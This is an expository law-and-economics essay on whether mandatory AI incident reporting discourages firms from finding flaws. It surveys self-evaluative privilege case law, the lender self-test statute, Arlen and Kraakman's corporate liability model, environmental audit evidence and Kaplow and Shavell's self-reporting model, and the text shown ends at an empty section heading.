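# The law-and-economics case that mandatory disclosure deters firms from detecting AI flaws

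## The argument and its first legal form, a privilege for internal reviews

Mandatory AI incident reporting legally requires companies that build or run AI systems to tell a public authority about specified failures or harms, so that regulators can learn of dangers that often only the companies can see. Some critics reply that this duty backfires because a company that must report the flaws it finds has a reason not to look for them. They predict a chilling effect, meaning that firms make less effort to find their own flaws because of the legal consequences of what they find.

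The objection is much older than AI. A hospital raised a version of it in a malpractice suit, and a federal judge accepted it in 1970. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, built a related problem into a formal model of corporate liability in 1994. The law-and-economics scholars Louis Kaplow, A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell modelled when wrongdoers report themselves and when sellers disclose risks. Judges considered the argument before these scholars built their models, and they had to weigh it against the claims of people who said they had been wronged.

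### Why a firm might prefer not to know

The argument runs like this:

1. Looking for flaws costs money and staff time, and the law leaves much of it to the firm's own choice.
2. A successful search produces knowledge, and usually records as well: test results, minutes, emails, a list of open problems.
3. The law attaches consequences to the knowledge and the records, and a firm that never looked escapes them.
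4. A firm that foresees this may search less, avoid the places where it expects bad news, or write down less of what it finds.

Knowing about a flaw can have three distinct legal consequences for a firm, which people often conflate. First, the firm may have a duty to report what it knows to an authority, whether or not anybody sues. Second, its records may be used in lawsuits. In pretrial discovery, a stage of US litigation, each side can demand the other's relevant documents. Under the federal rule that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied in *Gavin v. Nordstrom, Inc* (2026), a party may obtain any nonprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Third, a firm that knew of a danger and ignored it may owe punitive damages on top of compensation.

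Each consequence has its own remedy. A firm with a narrower reporting duty can still have to hand over documents in discovery, and keeping those documents from plaintiffs does not protect it from the regulator. Discovery and heavier penalties overlap, however, because internal records are often the best evidence of what a firm knew.

The firm's choice depends on its expected liability, which is the probability of a sanction multiplied by its size. Suppose a product has a hidden flaw and, if the firm never looks for it, an injured customer has a 10 percent chance of winning $10 million. Expected liability is then $1 million. Now suppose the firm spends $100,000 on a review, finds the flaw and records it. If a repair costs $500,000 and removes the danger, the firm has spent $600,000 to avoid $1 million in expected liability, so the review was worthwhile. If the repair costs $5 million, the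 review has left the firm worse off. The firm can pay for the repair, or it can leave the flaw alone and face a customer whose chance of winning has risen to, say, 40 percent because of the record. Expected liability would then be $4 million, before any punitive damages.

Under the same liability rules, a firm gains from searching for flaws if the repairs turn out to be cheap and loses if they turn out to be expensive, and it has to decide whether to search before it knows which it will find. Whether and how much this deters firms from searching is an empirical question that depends on the firms and their products.

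### The hospital case of 1970

Frank J. Bredice died on December 11, 1966, and Anne M. Bredice, the administrator of his estate, sued Doctors Hospital for malpractice. She asked for the minutes and reports of any hospital board or committee concerning his death. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970), Judge Corcoran refused to order the hospital to produce them.

The committees met because the standards of the Joint Commission on Accreditation of Hospitals called for medical staff to review their clinical work at least monthly, including selected deaths, infections, complications and errors in diagnosis. The Commission could not license anyone, but it had considerable power over a hospital's professional standing. The doctors spoke on the understanding that their discussions would stay private. Corcoran thought discovery would end such discussions, because no doctor would offer criticism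 that a lawyer might later use against a colleague. The meetings reviewed past treatment to improve future treatment, and he found an "overwhelming public interest" in keeping them confidential. He therefore recognized a qualified privilege, which a plaintiff could still overcome with evidence of extraordinary circumstances. He also remarked that later opinions of the treatment were not relevant to the case, a reason unrelated to incentives.

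A second ruling in the same suit, *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.*, kept the privilege in place in October 1970, and the federal appeals court in Washington affirmed in 1973.

The opinion offers little evidence for its prediction. Corcoran mentions the testimony of one doctor and names no hospital that had stopped its reviews. A hospital that dropped the meetings would also have risked its accreditation, so the doctors would more likely have kept meeting but said less or recorded less in the minutes. That loss of candour would be a real harm, but it is different from a decision not to look for problems.

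Most states passed statutes protecting medical reviews. The Environmental Law Reporter (1995) cites one count of 46 states with a statutory privilege, and another from 1988 in which only Maryland and Oregon gave no statutory protection. Some courts also extended the reasoning beyond hospitals to accounting records, academic peer review and a defence contractor's confidential assessment of its equal-employment practices. The doctrine became known as both the self-evaluative privilege and the self-critical analysis privilege.

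### A ship's safety committee

In December 1988 Kevin Dowling, first mate of the cruise ship S.S. Independence, slipped on deck during mooring and seriously injured his back. He blamed oil from a leaking roller chock, a device that keeps mooring lines from chafing, and asked for about a year's worth of minutes from the ship's safety committee. The company handed over only heavily redacted excerpts from four meetings that mentioned the leak, claiming the self-evaluative privilege for the rest. The trial judge upheld the privilege, and the jury found that the company had not been negligent. On appeal, a Ninth Circuit panel reversed the verdict and ordered a new trial in an opinion by Judge Hall (1992), *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc*.

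Hall wrote that other courts had generally required three things of a party claiming the privilege: the information must come from that party's own critical self-analysis, the public must have a strong interest in the free flow of that type of information, and discovery must be likely to curtail that flow. Hall added a fourth condition, that the party must have prepared the document expecting it to be confidential and must have kept it so. District courts later used these four conditions as a test, although Hall only recited them and never decided that the privilege exists.

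Even if the privilege existed, Hall held, it would not cover voluntary, routine safety reviews, because fear of discovery will "rarely, if ever" stop firms from conducting them. Firms still want to avoid lawsuits over unsafe conditions and a reputation for danger, which drives away employees and customers. Hall pointed to car makers, which kept running safety reviews after a 1981 case against Ford. In that case, a memorandum weighing the cost of safety measures had exposed the company to enormous punitive damages.

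Hall also doubted that routine reviews are confidential, since there seemed little point in collecting information about hazards on a ship and then keeping it from the people who work there.

Plaintiffs, however, need safety minutes, which may show what a company knew about a hazard, whether it thought the hazard dangerous, and whom it sent to fix it. Hall pointed out that a privilege for manufacturers' safety reviews would also block plaintiffs who must prove malice to win punitive damages and obstruct claims that a manufacturer concealed a known health risk.

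The observation about other motives is the most important reply to the chilling argument in the case law, but it rests on judgment, much as Corcoran's prediction did. The car makers' behaviour after 1981 is evidence that safety reviews did not disappear, but it doesn't show whether engineers kept asking the same questions or writing down the same answers. The wish to avoid lawsuits encourages reviews, as Hall describes, when the firm can afford to repair what it finds, but it can discourage them in a case like the $5 million repair.

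Hall found a chilling effect more plausible in one case, the investigation of an accident that has already happened. A review before an accident can prevent a lawsuit, so Hall thought it perverse to assume that fear of the lawsuit would stifle the review. A review after an accident can no longer prevent that particular claim, and candid analysis mainly supplies evidence.

Under Hall's distinction, the argument is a more serious objection to a duty to report harms that have already occurred than to a duty to report flaws found in routine testing. However, Hall was writing about discovery in litigation, not about reporting to regulators.

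### Why the Supreme Court refused a privilege for peer review

A court can reject a claim of privilege even when the worry behind it is sound, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1990), two years before *Dowling*. The university had denied tenure to Rosalie Tung, an associate professor at its Wharton School, and Tung filed a charge of discrimination based on race, sex and national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that investigates such charges, subpoenaed her tenure file and those of five male colleagues. The university withheld the evaluators' confidential letters and records of the committees' deliberations. It argued that disclosure would make evaluators less frank, and wanted the agency to show a particular need for the documents, beyond their relevance.

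Justice Blackmun, writing for a unanimous Court, was willing to assume that confidentiality matters to peer review, but he rejected the university's claim to a privilege. Federal Rule of Evidence 501 lets courts develop privileges case by case, but privileges keep evidence from the court, and the justices were reluctant to add to them where Congress had already considered the competing interests. Congress had extended employment discrimination law to universities in 1972, over objections about academic autonomy, and had given the EEOC access to any relevant evidence. It had protected confidentiality only by making it a crime for agency staff to publicise the material before proceedings began. Blackmun also thought that proof of discrimination, if there was any, would probably be in the files that the university wanted to withhold. He worried that employers could use the privilege to delay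 investigations, and he saw "no limiting principle" in the university's argument that would stop writers, publishers, musicians and law firms from seeking the same protection.

Blackmun addressed the chilling effect under the university's separate claim of academic freedom, and he called the injury speculative. He reasoned that not every peer review system is confidential, and that some evaluations would be disclosed even under the university's proposed rule, so the absence of a privilege could make matters only slightly worse. Some evaluators might become less candid, but others might respond by backing their judgments with specific examples. In that case disclosure would improve the reviews, a possibility that the four-step argument leaves out.

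### How federal courts treat the privilege now

The self-evaluative privilege has only scattered support in federal courts. Magistrate Judge Johnston (2017), in *Lund v. City of Rockford et al*, surveyed the case law circuit by circuit and found that no federal court of appeals had recognised it. District courts had sometimes applied it, often by assuming that it existed and then finding that it didn't cover the documents in dispute. Johnston criticised *Bredice* as thinly reasoned and called the *University of Pennsylvania* decision the privilege's "deathblow", since the Supreme Court had rejected the same rationale for peer review. That reading is broader than Blackmun's opinion requires, because the opinion relied heavily on what Congress had done about employment discrimination. Some district judges have therefore left the privilege open to a party that can prove a substantial chilling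 effect.

In *Lund*, Johnston also answered the argument directly. A freelance contributor to a local crime website complained about an arrest, and the police department produced an 88-page internal report, which the city handed over with most of the investigator's analysis blacked out. The argument for a privilege is that without one, an investigator must choose between an honest inquiry that will help plaintiffs and a superficial one that will not. Johnston denied that investigators face this choice, because one who wants the officers disciplined has every reason to explain the finding fully, and one who does not will simply clear them.

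This reasoning holds for candour in a report that finds fault. It is weaker on the larger question, because an investigator who clears an officer to avoid creating evidence is doing what the chilling argument predicts. Johnston thought this was a horribly pessimistic view of police investigators. The case also began with a citizen's sworn complaint, so we can learn little from it about problems that nobody outside the organisation has noticed.

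Even defenders of the doctrine concede that it is weak. In *Dispelling Suspicions as to the Existence of the Self-Evaluative Privilege*, an essay co-written by a judge, Lindsay and Solbakken observe that the New York courts that recognize the privilege tend to hedge their rulings with disclaimers. In March 2026, in *Guzman v. City of New York*, a federal court refused to let the city withhold a report on the death of a man in custody. The city had raised its peer-review privilege too late, and the court cited earlier decisions refusing such a privilege in civil rights cases. The law firm McGuireWoods tells practitioners in *New York City's "Peer Review" Privilege and Alligators in the Sewers* (2026) that narrow protections exist, mostly in medicine, but that the broader ones are "urban myths".

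The privilege survives most clearly in the District of Columbia, where it began. In December 2015 the federal district court there ruled in *Felder v. WMATA et al*, a case about a contractor's death on a transit authority job site. The plaintiff wanted the disciplinary memorandum the authority had written about its machine operator. Magistrate Judge Harvey let the authority redact its opinions and conclusions about the accident, but ordered it to hand over the description of the incident and of the discipline it had imposed. This version of the privilege does not protect facts or reviews conducted before an accident. In an earlier case, a court had refused to protect a confidential test of an escalator that later failed and hurt someone.

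Firms that want confidentiality now turn to their lawyers. Heller, Ongun and colleagues (2025) report in *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations* that the Sixth Circuit reversed an order to produce documents from two internal investigations that FirstEnergy began after federal charges. Attorney-client privilege protected the documents, as did the work-product doctrine, which covers material that a party prepares because of expected litigation. Earlier that year, in *Greer v. County of San Diego* (2025, opinion by Judge Graber), a dispute about attorney-client privilege, the Ninth Circuit likewise reversed an order to unseal documents of the county's Critical Incident Review Board.

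Ordinary safety paperwork does not qualify. In *Gavin*, a mirror fell on a customer in a Nordstrom changing room, and an employee filled in the store's standard incident form. Nordstrom argued that it had expected a claim and had sent the form straight to its in-house lawyers. The court still ordered Nordstrom to produce the form, because a business would write such a report whether or not anyone sued.

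The old argument is still used in debates over privilege. In a National Law Review commentary, a lawyer warns that a privileged self-assessment could now expose a client to more risk than doing nothing. The lawyer sides with OneTaste, which is appealing a July 2025 ruling, and offers a prediction without data on how many firms have stopped doing such assessments.

### The lender's self-test

Blackmun had left the balance to Congress, which set it for lenders in 1996 with the U.S. Code's *§ 1691c–1*. The section is part of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. When a lender runs or commissions a self-test to find out how well it complies with the Act, neither a loan applicant nor a government agency may obtain or use the report or results in a lawsuit, examination or investigation under the Act.

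A lender that identifies a possible violation keeps the privilege only if it has taken, or is taking, appropriate corrective action. It loses the privilege if it voluntarily releases the results or relies on them as a defence. Once a court has found a violation, or the lender has admitted one, the results may also be used, but only to set a penalty or remedy.

Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's regulation, *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, a self-test is privileged only if it creates information that the lender could not get from its own loan files. The standard example is sending in testers who pose as borrowers. The privilege does not cover a statistical analysis of existing loans, however revealing, or the fact that a test took place, its method, its scope or its dates. Once a violation is more likely than not, the lender must address its cause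 and effects, for example by changing a policy or compensating an applicant whom the test identified as a victim. A test that finds no violation is also privileged. The privilege does not apply in a suit that rests solely on state lending law.

This privilege is much stricter than the one in *Bredice*, where Corcoran protected the hospital's minutes whether or not the hospital improved anything. Congress protects the lender's results only if the lender acts on any problems they reveal, so a firm cannot use the privilege to hide a known problem it has not addressed. In the earlier numerical example, such a privilege would remove the document that raises the customer's chance of winning, but only if the firm pays for the repair, so it does little for a firm that fears finding a $5 million problem.

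The regulation also excludes any data collection that the law or a government authority requires, although the statute does not expressly contain this exclusion. The exclusion makes sense if the privilege is an incentive, since a firm that must run a test needs no reward for running it. But judges concerned with fairness have tended to favor protecting compelled reports. Hall suggested that it may be unfair to make a party give its opponent damaging assessments that the government forced it to write, and the District of Columbia courts have sometimes listed a mandatory government report as one of the conditions for protection. Whether compelled reports deserve more or less secrecy than voluntary ones depends on whether the privilege is meant to encourage testing or to treat firms fairly.

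### Privilege and the duty to report

These rules all govern who may obtain or use a document, and none by itself cancels a duty to tell a regulator that something went wrong. The self-evaluative privilege has been weakest against public authorities. Hall's opinion cites *FTC v. TRW* (1980), which held that the privilege does not apply when a government agency, rather than a private litigant, seeks the documents. In 2000 the Fifth Circuit considered whether Kaiser Aluminum could invoke a "self-evaluation" privilege against subpoenas from the federal mine-safety regulator, which was investigating an accident that caused many injuries at a Kaiser plant. According to Johnston, the court refused to apply the privilege and left open whether it exists. The lender's self-test privilege does bind agencies, but only in matters under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and only for tests the lender chose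 to run.

A reporting duty and a privilege can therefore coexist, as they did in *Felder*. An oversight body required the transit authority to investigate the accident, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia still let the authority withhold its conclusions from the dead man's estate. A legislature could attach the same kind of protection to AI incident reports. That would help if developers mainly fear private lawsuits, but it wouldn't help a developer that fears the regulator's response to the report.

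## Arlen's 1994 model: when liability discourages a firm from monitoring

The lender's self-test privilege makes sense only if a firm's own findings can cost it more than they save. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, worked out when this happens to a firm that is liable for its employees' crimes. She later restated the result with Reinier Kraakman, another law professor, in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997). This section follows that article, which includes a formal model.

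The argument starts from strict vicarious liability, the traditional US rule that a company is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if they broke company rules. One economic reason for the rule is that employees often cannot pay a fine that matches the harm they do, especially if the fine must also make up for wrongs that go undetected. The company usually has more money and can often monitor its staff more cheaply than the government can. If it has to pay for their wrongs, it should want to prevent them. Arlen showed that this reasoning does not hold for some of the steps a firm can take.

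### Preventive and policing measures

A preventive measure reduces wrongs without making the authorities more likely to sanction the firm for those that remain. Arlen and Kraakman give the examples of strict accounting for chemical waste, tighter security at drug warehouses, and pay that depends on long-run profits. A policing measure, such as monitoring, investigating or reporting, makes the authorities more likely to detect and sanction a wrong. Examples include a securities firm recording its brokers' calls and an airline giving its pilots random drug tests.

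In the formal model, an employee commits a wrong if the benefit is at least *c*(*P*) + *p*(*M*)*W*. Here *c*(*P*) is the trouble and expense of committing the wrong, which rises with the firm's spending on prevention, *P*. The expected punishment, *p*(*M*)*W*, is the probability of detection times the employee's wealth, *W*, which is the most the state can take. The probability of detection rises with the firm's spending on monitoring, *M*. Both kinds of spending deter employees. But *p* also determines how often the firm pays, so monitoring, unlike prevention, makes each remaining wrong more expensive for the firm.

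Monitoring therefore both lowers and raises the firm's expected liability. It lowers liability because fewer employees offend, which Arlen and Kraakman call the deterrent effect. It raises liability because the firm pays for a larger share of the offences that still occur, which they call the liability enhancement effect. Liability can rise even if the firm doesn't report what it finds. Prosecutors who suspect an offence can subpoena the firm's records, and a company has no Fifth Amendment right to withhold them. Employees may also report the offence, sometimes for a bounty.

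### A numerical illustration

Suppose, for illustration, that a firm's employees commit 100 wrongs a year if it does not monitor them, and that each wrong does harm of 1. For each wrong, the firm has a 10 percent chance of being fined 10. Its expected liability is 100 × 0.1 × 10 = 100, which equals the harm done. Monitoring would cost 10 and cut the wrongs to 60, but it would also raise the chance of a fine to 30 percent, so expected liability would rise to 60 × 0.3 × 10 = 180.

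Monitoring would lower the total cost to society from 100 to 70 (60 in harm and 10 for monitoring). But the firm's costs would rise from 100 to 190, so it does not monitor. Raising the fine increases this difference. At a fine of 20, the firm would expect to pay 200 in fines without monitoring and 360 with it.

Monitoring lowers liability only if it cuts the number of wrongs by a larger factor than it raises the chance of a sanction. Here the chance triples, so wrongs would have to fall below a third of their old number, to 33 or fewer. To also cover the cost of monitoring, wrongs would have to fall below 30.

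A firm may also monitor too little even when monitoring reduces its liability. In one of Arlen and Kraakman's examples, monitoring cuts the wrongs from five to two and raises the chance of detection from one in five to one in three. Society avoids three wrongs, but the firm's expected liability falls only from one fine to two-thirds of a fine. If the fine is three times the harm of a wrong, which is the right level for a one-in-three chance of detection, the firm saves only the harm of one wrong. A fine of nine times the harm would give it the full benefit of monitoring. But the firm would then expect to pay three times the harm for each remaining wrong, so it would overspend on prevention and produce too little.

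The model shows that the perverse effect is possible, not that it is common. Its size depends on how strongly employees respond to monitoring and on how much of what the firm learns reaches the authorities. If the authorities learned none of it, monitoring would not raise the firm's liability.

To be deterred, employees also have to believe that the firm is monitoring. Suppose the firm in the illustration announces that it will monitor, and its employees believe it, so the wrongs fall to 60. If the firm then secretly doesn't monitor, the chance of a sanction stays at 10 percent and it expects to pay 60, whereas monitoring as promised would cost it 190. Employees who understand this will not believe the announcement. Arlen and Kraakman think the problem is worst for investigating and reporting, which happen after a wrong and can no longer deter it. A firm can sometimes build a reputation for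 following through, but only if its employees can tell whether it did.

### Removing the penalty for looking

Use immunity would let the authorities use the firm's findings against its employees but not against the firm. In the illustration, the firm's chance of a sanction would stay at 10 percent after it began monitoring, and its expected liability would be 60 × 0.1 × 10 = 60. Adding the cost of monitoring would bring its total cost to 70, compared with 100 without monitoring, so it would monitor.

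Arlen and Kraakman doubt that this would work in practice. They say it "strains credulity" that a firm would hand over evidence of a wrong and trust prosecutors to ignore it while building a separate case from other evidence. Fines would also have to stay high because the chance of a sanction would stay low, and some firms cannot pay high fines. Arlen and Kraakman cite a finding that 35.7 percent of organisations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm they had caused.

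They generally prefer composite liability, under which a firm faces a high default penalty, or a lower residual one if it monitored, investigated and reported. The residual fine is the harm divided by the new probability of a sanction. In the illustration, this is 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.33, so expected liability is again 60 × 0.3 × 3.33 = 60.

| | Wrongs | Chance of sanction | Fine | Expected liability | Liability plus monitoring |
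|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 100 | 10% | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Monitoring, strict liability | 60 | 30% | 10 | 180 | 190 |
| Monitoring, use immunity | 60 | 10% | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Monitoring, composite liability | 60 | 30% | 3.33 | 60 | 70 |

Use immunity and composite liability cost this firm the same if it monitors as promised. Once its employees expect monitoring, however, the firm could skip it and save 10 under use immunity, whereas under composite liability it would lose the lower fine. With a default fine of 10, skipping monitoring would still save the firm money, since it would expect to pay 60 × 0.1 × 10 = 60 instead of 70. The default fine therefore has to be at least 11.67 to make the promise of monitoring credible.

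The default fine may have to be higher still to make the firm report. Suppose the firm has found a wrong that the government has only a 20 percent chance of finding on its own. Reporting it costs the firm 3.33 for certain, so staying silent must cost at least 3.33 on average, which requires a default fine of at least 16.67. Kaplow and Shavell derived a related condition for individuals who report themselves.

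Arlen and Kraakman see other advantages in composite liability. It lets the government use everything the firm knows against the employees responsible, which use immunity also allows in theory but a privilege does not. The residual fine also gives the firm a reason to take preventive measures that no court would think to require. A rule that exempted a diligent firm from liability would weaken that reason. It would also make the firm's products too cheap, because their price would not include the harm that diligence failed to prevent.

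### What courts would have to know

Composite liability is hard for courts to apply. They must estimate the harm and the probability of detection, without letting hindsight make the wrong look easy to catch. They must also judge whether the firm monitored enough and find out whether it kept quiet about something it had detected.

Arlen and Kraakman argue that the task is easier than it looks. A court need only ask whether some further step would have prevented more harm than it cost, as in an ordinary negligence case, without finding the ideal level of monitoring. The default fine can be rough as long as it is high enough. They concede that a simpler rule is better where employees can see the monitoring or already trust the firm to do it. Under that rule, the court lowers the fine as the probability of detection rises, without judging the firm's conduct.

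Mistakes by the court matter most if a firm gets either the full reduction in its fine or none. A firm that expects not to get credit for reporting, perhaps because its staff will hide what they find, may then stop monitoring too. Arlen and Kraakman therefore usually favour several levels of penalty, with partial credit for a firm that does only one of its duties.

The federal Sentencing Guidelines for organisations, adopted in 1991, were already a composite regime, but Arlen and Kraakman thought their fine discounts were badly designed. A large firm that reported a crime, cooperated and accepted responsibility might have its fine cut by only half. The firm would then gain from reporting only if the government had at least a 50 percent chance of discovering the crime anyway.

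### Environmental audits

Environmental law became the main testing ground for these ideas. Many firms audit their own environmental compliance. In 1993, the brewer Coors faced a $1.05 million fine over emissions that its own audit had revealed. By the end of 1996, according to Arlen and Kraakman, at least 18 states had some form of privilege for audit reports. The statutes varied, but generally kept the reports out of civil, criminal and administrative proceedings if the firm promptly disclosed and corrected the violations. Some states added immunity from penalties.

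The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to grant blanket immunity. Its self-policing policy of December 1995 offered leniency if a firm found a violation through an audit, corrected it promptly, cooperated and planned how to prevent a recurrence. The EPA would then generally waive the part of the penalty that reflects the gravity of the violation, and would not recommend prosecution. This is closer to composite liability, because the firm must take these steps to earn the reduction. Arlen and Kraakman still worried that the remaining penalties would be too low.

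They thought an audit privilege combined with strict liability was better than strict liability alone, but worse than a well-designed composite regime. A privilege hides the audit from prosecutors, so it also protects the employees who caused the pollution and makes the government spend money finding out what the firm already knows. It favours audits over other kinds of policing. It also removes a deterrent to auditing without giving the firm a positive reason to audit, which matters when employees doubt that any audit will happen.

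Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, reached a similar remedy. In their model, a firm needs incentives both to test for compliance and to achieve it, and the law can align the two by making fines depend on how hard the firm investigated.

In a 1996 article on the perverse incentives of audit immunity, the law professor David Dana raised a different objection. He argued that immunity leads firms to move money from preventing violations to auditing for them, and that audits deter less. Arlen and Kraakman agreed that the money would move but thought this was good, since firms were auditing too little. They added that a firm would still spend the right amount on prevention as long as its expected sanction equalled the harm.

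That answer works better for a privilege than for immunity. A privilege leaves the fine in place, and legislators can in principle raise it to offset the lower chance of detection. Full immunity removes the fine for any violation the firm reports, so the expected sanction can easily fall below the harm, and Dana's worry applies again.

### What happened to pollution and compliance

Later evidence fits this distinction. Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, followed industries within each state from 1989 to 2003 to estimate how the statutes affected total toxic emissions and the number of government inspections. They controlled for lasting differences between the industries and for changes over time that affected all of them. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce both pollution and inspections, while sweeping immunity raised both. Guerrero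 (2011), in *Essays in Regulatory Economics*, concluded that limited protection is effective but excessive protection is counterproductive. The result for privilege also appears in the journal version, Guerrero and Innes (2013), *Self-Policing Statutes*.

This is the best evidence that protecting a firm's findings can do some good, but it is indirect. Guerrero and Innes measured emissions and inspections, not audits, so they infer that privilege worked by encouraging firms to audit. Something else that changed in the same states could explain part of the result. Almost all the states that granted immunity also had a privilege, so the harm Guerrero and Innes attribute to immunity is mostly harm from adding it to a privilege. They also cite a 2006 study by Sarah Stafford, which found that self-policing policies generally made firms more likely to disclose violations.

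The violations that firms disclosed were often minor. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) set out to assess the EPA's policy in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, and the published study examined all the cases in the policy's docket from 1994 to 1999. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* reports that more than 90 percent of the disclosed violations concerned reporting or recordkeeping. Firms may not have been looking for serious violations, or they may have found them and kept quiet. Serious violations may also be rarer, and the docket does not record what firms left out.

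In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that firms which voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. They also found that regulators shifted enforcement away from these firms. However, an earlier version of the paper (Toffel and Short 2008) found these effects only among facilities with clean compliance records, which suggests that a reward for disclosure works best on firms that were already fairly careful.

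*Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011) studied manufacturing facilities in Michigan and found no significant long-run effect of auditing on compliance or on the probability of an inspection. The statistical model accounted for facilities' choice of whether to audit. Larger and more strictly regulated facilities were more likely to audit, and those with poor compliance records were less likely.

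Arlen's model would predict the reluctance of poor compliers to audit, since a firm with many violations has the most to lose from finding them. But a badly run plant might neglect both its audits and its compliance without considering liability at all. And if audits do little for long-run compliance, as in Michigan, then discouraging them would do less damage than critics fear.

### Employees' wrongs and a duty to report

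Arlen's model concerns a firm's liability for wrongs committed by its employees, not a duty to report. Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about intentional wrongs, but they say their conclusions about the basic structure of liability also apply to unintentional ones "when liability for the underlying activity is governed by a strict liability rule". The right fines may differ for unintentional wrongs, because firms tend to pay employees higher wages to cover the employees' own expected liability for accidents. Private lawsuits raise further problems that they set aside, such as damages so generous that victims become careless. Arlen's later *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2012) covers both intentional crimes and harms from a firm's normal operations.

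Monitoring a person also differs from testing a product. In the basic model, monitoring helps because employees fear getting caught. Testing cannot deter a flaw, but it helps because the firm can repair what it finds. A test that leads to a repair before anyone is hurt is partly a preventive measure, so the perverse effect is weaker. The effect is strongest for flaws that the firm finds but cannot fix cheaply, like the one with the $5 million repair in the earlier example.

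Arlen and Kraakman want firms to report every wrong they detect, so the model is not an argument against mandatory reporting. They propose composite liability to make reporting worthwhile for firms. But in discussing states where a firm had to report violations to keep its audit privilege, they noted that auditing could raise the firm's expected liability unless the law also reduced the penalty for firms that reported.

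## Self-reporting and product disclosure: what the Kaplow, Polinsky and Shavell models show

Under composite liability, a firm reports a wrong only if reporting would cost it no more, on average, than staying silent. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) builds a general model of law enforcement around the same condition.

### Violators who know what they did

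In Kaplow and Shavell's model, people decide whether to commit an act that benefits them and harms others. An authority examines each person with probability *p*, and a violator it catches pays a sanction *s*. A person therefore commits the act if the benefit is at least *ps*, the expected sanction. The model then adds the option to self-report. A violator who reports avoids examination but pays a sanction *r* with certainty, so violators report if and only if *r* is at most *ps*.

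The best policy sets *r* equal to *ps*. Violators then pay the same on average as before, so deterrence does not change, but the authority no longer has to examine those who report. Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms break a rule, the authority examines 10 percent of firms, and the sanction is $10 million. Without self-reporting, the authority examines 100 firms and catches about 20 violators. If it charges $1 million, or slightly less, for a reported violation, all 200 violators report, and it examines only 10 percent of the other 800 firms. It then carries out 80 examinations instead of 100 and learns of every violation.

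Kaplow and Shavell find other advantages of self-reporting. Violators who dislike risk are better off paying a known sum than taking a chance on being caught, and an early report of a toxic spill may help limit the damage. But self-reporting does not always save money. Police have to stay at the roadside even if some speeding drivers confess, and for minor violations the cost of processing reports can exceed the savings.

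The paper thus favours self-reporting. Its model has no chilling effect, because violators already know what they did. Kaplow and Shavell say their analysis also covers accidents, such as leaks that occur despite a firm's precautions, but the firm still knows about the leaks it reports. Near the end, they say one reason people fail to report is that they may not know the nature of their acts. For example, a firm may be unaware that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. They do not ask whether the sanctions might lead a firm to stay unaware.

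### When the firm has to search first

A search stage can be added to their model to answer that question. The extension that follows is not in Kaplow and Shavell's paper.

A flaw exists with probability *q*. The firm can search for it at a cost of *k*, and a search always finds a flaw that is there. Fixing a found flaw is worth *V* to the firm after the cost of the repair. The firm still owes a penalty for having had the flaw, and it chooses the cheaper of reporting, which costs *r*, and concealment, which costs *ps* on average. A firm that never searched pays *u* if the authority catches the flaw. The firm searches if

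*k* < *q*(*V* + *pu* − min(*r*, *ps*)).

A firm that searches gains the value of the repair and avoids the expected penalty for an unknown flaw, *pu*, but it must then bear the penalty for a known flaw.

Let *q* = 0.2, *p* = 0.1, *V* = 0.3 and *u* = 4, with all sums in millions of dollars. The expected penalty for an unknown flaw is then 0.4, or $400,000.

| Rule | Expected cost of a known flaw | Expected cost of an unknown flaw | Firm searches if *k* is below |
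|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report; penalty of 6 for a known flaw | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Duty to report; *s* = 10, *r* = 1 | 1 | 0.4 | never searches |
| Duty to report; *s* = 10, *r* cut to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Duty to report; *s* = 10, *r* = 1, *u* raised to 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |

Without a duty to report, the firm searches if the search costs less than $20,000. If the law requires reports and charges $1 million for each reported flaw, the firm does not search even when searching is free. Critics predict this chilling effect, but it comes from the penalties, not from the reporting itself. If a reported flaw cost the firm $600,000, the same as a known flaw did before the duty, the firm would search as much as before.

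The law also discouraged searches before there was any duty to disclose, because it punished known flaws more heavily than unknown ones. If the penalties had been equal, the firm would have searched at any cost below *qV*, or $60,000.

Cutting the penalty for a reported flaw to $200,000 raises the limit to $100,000, five times the limit without a duty. But flaws then cost the firm less, so it has less reason to prevent them, as with the sweeping immunity that Guerrero and Innes studied.

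The last rule in the table keeps the $1 million penalty for reporting but punishes ignorance as heavily as concealment. The penalties for known and unknown flaws then cancel out, and the limit is $60,000. This preserves deterrence but is harsh on a firm that could not have found the flaw with any reasonable search, a case the extension leaves out.

Pfaff and Sanchirico pointed out that violators in Kaplow and Shavell's model never have to investigate, and proposed a scheme with the same structure. A firm that discloses a violation pays a fine equal to the harm. A firm that stays silent, whether or not it investigated, faces a fine high enough that even a firm that never investigated would expect to pay the full harm. They warned that firms may disclose lesser violations to distract the regulator from serious ones. The regulator must also keep making random checks, because a firm that has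 not investigated has nothing to disclose.

They also propose an extra fine for any harm the firm would have fixed if it had known about it. They call this "inverse negligence". It reverses the usual approach of criminal law, which punishes a firm more severely if it knew about a harm and did nothing.

The extension assumes that searching does not change a firm's chance of getting caught. If search records made detection more likely, as in Arlen's model, concealing a flaw would cost more. But a firm that can report for a fixed penalty never has to pay more than that penalty, so a moderate *r* also limits how much the firm's own records can cost it.

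### Disclosure to buyers

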